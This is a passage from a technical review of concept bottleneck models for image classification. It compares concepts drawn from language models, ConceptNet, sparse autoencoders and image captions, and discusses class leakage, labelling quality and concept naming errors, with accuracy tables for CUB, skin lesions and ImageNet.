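| GPT-3 | 86.40% | 65.13% | 74.31% | 43.68% | 71.95% |
| ConceptNet | 86.30% | 63.62% | 2.19% | 42.49% | 71.52% |

GPT-3's lead over ConceptNet is at most 1.5 points on four datasets. ConceptNet lacks most of the species names in CUB, and its 2.19% accuracy there probably means that hardly any concepts were left, since even untrained random concepts reached 69% on CUB with a similar network. GPT-3's main advantage here was that it could write concepts for every class.

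*Concepts from Representations* compares three sources of concepts using the same selection procedure: a language model given only class names, WordNet, and descriptions of the task's own images. The image descriptions gave the highest average accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CUB. In a separate study, 39 volunteers rated explanations based on image descriptions above those based on class names alone, judging whether the concepts were visible, described the image and had a causal link to the class. However, the selection procedure may favour image descriptions because it picks the phrases that best reconstruct CLIP's image vectors, and the descriptions came from groups of images that a program had identified using those same vectors.

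### Concepts from inside a trained classifier

De Santis and colleagues take their concepts from the classifier that the CBM is meant to replace. Their system, M-CBM, finds these concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild the classifier's internal vector from a list of numbers that are mostly zero for any one image. Because only a few numbers can be nonzero at once, each tends to correspond to one recurring pattern, such as a dark stripe through a bird's eye.

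The rest of the procedure turns these unnamed patterns into a CBM:

1. A program drops patterns that are almost never active, as long as this barely affects how well the classifier works on the rebuilt vectors.
2. For each remaining pattern, GPT-4.1 sees ten images that activate it strongly, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that don't activate it. It writes a short name, which may not be a class name. A program merges names that are nearly identical.
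3. GPT-4.1 labels about 1,000 images per concept as showing the concept or not. It receives 25 images at a time, along with the name and 25 reference images that activate the pattern most.
4. A new concept layer learns from these labels, and a sparse linear layer predicts the class.

De Santis and colleagues trained new units for the concept layer instead of using the autoencoder's own, because the name given to a pattern is only a hypothesis about what it represents and is hard to verify. The procedure produced 278 concepts for CUB, 73 for skin lesions (the ISIC2018 dataset) and 2,648 for ImageNet. Naming and labelling cost about 16 cents per concept, or roughly $420 for ImageNet.

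### Accuracy with leakage controlled

VLG-CBM's usual labels can reveal the class, so De Santis and colleagues corrected this before using it as a baseline by making its detector search every image for every concept. On CUB, the corrected version reached 69.1% accuracy with about five contributing concepts per prediction, while the original had reached 75.8% with a slightly stricter limit on the number of concepts. They couldn't run the corrected version on ImageNet, where they estimated the search would take about 300 days on one graphics processor.

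The table shows accuracy when five concepts account, on average, for 95% of a class's total. "Black box" is the original classifier without concepts.

| Model | Source of concepts | CUB | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | – | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| M-CBM | The black box | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| VLG-CBM, every image searched | Language model | 69.1% | 64.6% | – |
| Label-free CBM | Language model | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |

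M-CBM beats the better language-model list by 4.6 points on birds, 8.2 on skin lesions and 10.0 on ImageNet. It trails the black box by 3.0, 6.6 and 4.0 points, respectively. Its lead shrinks when explanations can be longer. Averaged over six limits from 5 to 30 concepts, its lead over Label-free CBM on CUB is 3.1 points instead of 15.6.

The limit of five reduces leakage but does not remove it. De Santis and colleagues replaced M-CBM's concept names with random ones such as "bird pizza" before the labelling step and withheld the reference images. The real concepts gave higher accuracy with three to five concepts per prediction, but with ten or more, the random names gave about the same accuracy. Even at the tightest limits, accuracy with the random names was far above chance.

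### How much of the gain comes from the vocabulary?

The three CBMs in the table differ in how their images were labelled as well as in their concept lists. M-CBM used GPT-4.1, VLG-CBM used Grounding DINO, and Label-free CBM used CLIP. A better labeller could raise accuracy with any vocabulary.

The labeller seems to matter a great deal. De Santis and colleagues kept the autoencoder's patterns but replaced GPT-4.1 with a weaker open-weight model, InternVL3.5, for naming and labelling. Accuracy fell only to 71.4% on CUB but to 56.8% on ImageNet, below Label-free CBM's 62.2%. InternVL3.5 gave many patterns similar, generic names, so merging left 1,768 ImageNet concepts instead of 2,648. Both runs used the same patterns, so finding good ones is not enough. Using GPT-4.1 to label images for a language model's list, with equally good reference images, would show how much of the remaining lead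 comes from the vocabulary.

M-CBM's units also predict their own labels much better than VLG-CBM's do, with a concept AUC of 0.90 against 0.62 on CUB. Each system's own labeller produced those labels, so the scores measure how well the units learned them and not whether they are correct. De Santis and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's labels with CUB's human labels and found 65.9% agreement when the model was given only the concept's name and 69.5% with reference images. Showing it one image at a time raised agreement to 74.0%, but would have increased the cost of labelling ImageNet from $370 to $9,250. Some of the disagreement is due to mistakes by the crowd workers who labelled CUB.

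The language model's lists also had faults. For skin lesions, they included "warm to the touch", which a photograph can't show, and "medical report", which the images don't contain. A concept taken from the classifier must at least correspond to something the classifier responds to in the images.

### Classifying from a caption

*Caption Bottleneck Models*, published in July 2026, classifies images using captions instead of a list of concepts. A small multimodal model, Qwen3-VL, writes several captions for each image, guided by a checklist of features such as colour, shape and markings. A program replaces class names and broader group terms in the captions with a neutral phrase such as "the object". RoBERTa, a text classifier, then learns to predict the class from the captions alone.

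The program extracts the concepts after the classifier is trained. For training images that the classifier gets right, it deletes one phrase at a time from a caption and records how much the total for the correct class falls. If deleting "black mask" lowers the total from 5.0 to 3.5, that phrase has an importance of 1.5. The program then groups similar phrases into a list for each class.

This is a looser bottleneck than a CBM. RoBERTa is a deep network, so its predictions are not sums that a user can check by hand, and it has no per-class weights to count. On a flower dataset, its accuracy was 84.2%, compared with more than 94% for several CBMs that classify from image vectors.

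To compare vocabularies under a fixed number of weights, the paper replaces the language model's list in VLG-CBM with the discovered concepts. At an NEC of 5, accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.5 points (from 75.8% to 76.3% on CUB). This is weak evidence for the discovered concepts, because the experiment used the original VLG-CBM labelling, and with that labelling random words also come close to the black box's accuracy on CUB.

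### Can a caption give away the class?

The paper calls its design "leakage-free" by construction because the classifier never receives the image or any graded scores, and because the captioning model stays fixed, so training can't make it encode hidden information in the captions. This rules out two routes for leakage that affect ordinary CBMs. A user can also read everything the classifier receives.

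A caption can carry information about the class beyond what its words mean. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of male cardinals and male summer tanagers, which are both red. The captioning model describes 90% of the cardinals as "crimson" and 90% of the tanagers as "scarlet". A user takes both words to mean red, which leaves one bit of uncertainty about the species. A classifier that learns the pattern will be right 90% of the time from the colour word alone, because the choice of word removes 0.53 of that bit. This is leakage in the sense used for concept scores, except that the choice of synonym carries the extra information instead of the decimals of a score. Sentence length and word order could carry information in the same way.

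Removing class names doesn't prevent this, and a filter that looks for listed words can miss other names for the class. *Concepts from Representations* gives an example from a different system. One of its top three concepts for the passion flower is "unique corona structures of Passiflora genus", which contains the flower's scientific name.

The captioning model may also recognise the bird and describe what that species usually looks like. For example, it may mention a cardinal's black face when the bird is facing away and the photograph doesn't show its face. The classifier then relies on the meaning of "black face", but the concept isn't grounded in the photograph.

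Results on CUB give some reason to suspect hints of this kind. A classifier using captions identified 76.9% of the birds, while Saralajew and colleagues reached only 37.5% using human concept labels for individual photographs. Captions can include details that CUB's attributes omit, and the human labels are noisy, so hints may not explain the whole difference. The lower accuracy on flowers also shows that captions don't always reveal the class. A more direct test would be to have another model reword every caption without changing its meaning. If accuracy fell without retraining, the classifier must have relied partly on the original wording.

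### How few concepts are enough?

*ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, October 2026) starts with thousands of patterns from a sparse autoencoder and keeps only those that a task needs. It trains an ordinary classifier, the teacher, and builds a small concept model that imitates it, adding one concept at a time. At each step, the method finds the images on which the two models differ most. It then looks for parts of those images that matter to the teacher but not yet to the concept model, and shortlists the patterns active there.

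Write R for the part of the teacher's outputs that the current concepts don't explain, and c for a candidate's scores on all the images. The program adds the candidate with the highest value of

‖cᵀR‖ / ‖c‖.

Suppose the concept model underestimates "chainsaw" by 2 on each of two images and makes no error on two others. A "toothed chain" pattern with scores of (1, 1, 0, 0) gets 4/√2 ≈ 2.83. A "metal" pattern active in all four images gets 4/2 = 2, so the "toothed chain" pattern is added.

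The table compares AnyBottle with adding patterns at random. Each gap is the concept model's accuracy minus the teacher's, in percentage points, with every class counting equally. The first four datasets are small sets of ImageNet classes.

| Dataset | Classes | AnyBottle: concepts | AnyBottle: gap | Random: concepts | Random: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (varied objects) | 10 | 34 | +0.3 | 185 | +0.2 |
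| Dog breeds | 10 | 37 | −1.8 | 129 | −1.4 |
| Animals and machines | 20 | 76 | −0.3 | 150 | −0.9 |
| Machines | 15 | 110 | +0.3 | 265 | +0.4 |
| Flowers | 102 | 166 | +1.1 | 231 | +1.0 |
| Skin lesions | 7 | 447 | −2.2 | 428 | −11.7 |

A few dozen well-chosen concepts can therefore be enough for a simple task, and the number depends more on the difficulty of the task than on the number of classes. Individual predictions may need fewer. The researchers train the final layer to work with any number of concepts from the start of the list, so the classifier can stop adding concepts once its confidence is high enough. It needed two concepts to pass 90% confidence on an image of a gorilla, and 14 to reach 95% on an image of a polar bear.

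On every dataset except skin lesions, random selection was about as accurate as careful selection but needed 1.4 to 5.4 times as many concepts. Careful selection mainly made the list shorter, which makes it easier to check and leaves less room for information that the concept names don't describe.

These totals are not comparable with an NEC because they count the whole vocabulary. Each class may put a weight on every concept, so the Imagenette model could have an NEC of 34. The totals also rely on graded scores. With yes-or-no scores, AnyBottle needed 90 concepts on Imagenette and 335 on flowers. The extra detail in graded scores evidently reduces the number of concepts needed, though part of that detail may reflect real differences in how strongly a concept is present.

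AnyBottle used fewer concepts than Label-free CBM and three other systems on all but one dataset. But each system used its own image network as the teacher, so Stammer and colleagues compare each system with its teacher instead of comparing accuracies directly. They define faithfulness as agreement with the teacher, which they distinguish from correctness. For example, if the teacher recognises waterbirds by the water, AnyBottle will select a concept for water.

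### Fixed and discovered lists

According to *Position* (2025), a paper on uses for sparse autoencoders, the basic difference is that a CBM's designer specifies the concepts before training, while an autoencoder learns them during training. An expert can check a list written in advance, whether a person or a language model wrote it. Tapli and colleagues favour such lists partly for this reason. A haematologist, for instance, could specify the cell shapes that a blood-cell classifier should use. Tapli and colleagues also argue that methods which extract concepts from images tend to miss abstract ideas and relations between things.

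But the expert can list only concepts that people already know to look for. De Santis and colleagues point to the chess program AlphaZero. Other researchers extracted concepts from it and taught them to grandmasters. A fixed list for chess would probably have left those concepts out.

A discovered list of concepts is specific to the network it came from. When *Concepts from Representations* used concepts extracted from one image encoder to build a CBM on another, accuracy fell. Anyone who changes the network may therefore have to discover, name and check the concepts again.

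The names can also be wrong. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) gives each autoencoder unit the word whose CLIP vector is closest to the unit's direction. When De Santis and colleagues ran this system on an image of a melanoma, the two concepts that contributed most were "magnesium" and "ted". *Discover-then-Name* includes a user study in which people see the 12 images that most activate a unit, then judge whether the images share a concept and whether the word describes it. AnyBottle's naming program is more thorough and can edit images to test possible names, but it still named one unit "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet", although several of the unit's top images seem to show a chainsaw handle.

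The effect of a wrong name depends on when naming happens. M-CBM labels its training images using the names, so a vague or mistaken name produces poor labels and can lower accuracy. AnyBottle names its units after choosing them, so a bad name does not lower its accuracy, and someone has to look at the images to find the error. That is feasible for 34 concepts but much harder for M-CBM's 2,648.

Experts can also reject a proposed concept more easily than a discovered one. They can simply delete "hospital ruler" from a proposed list for skin cancer, because no model depends on it yet. If the same concept is in a discovered list, the original classifier has probably been using it, and other concepts may still carry the information after it is deleted.
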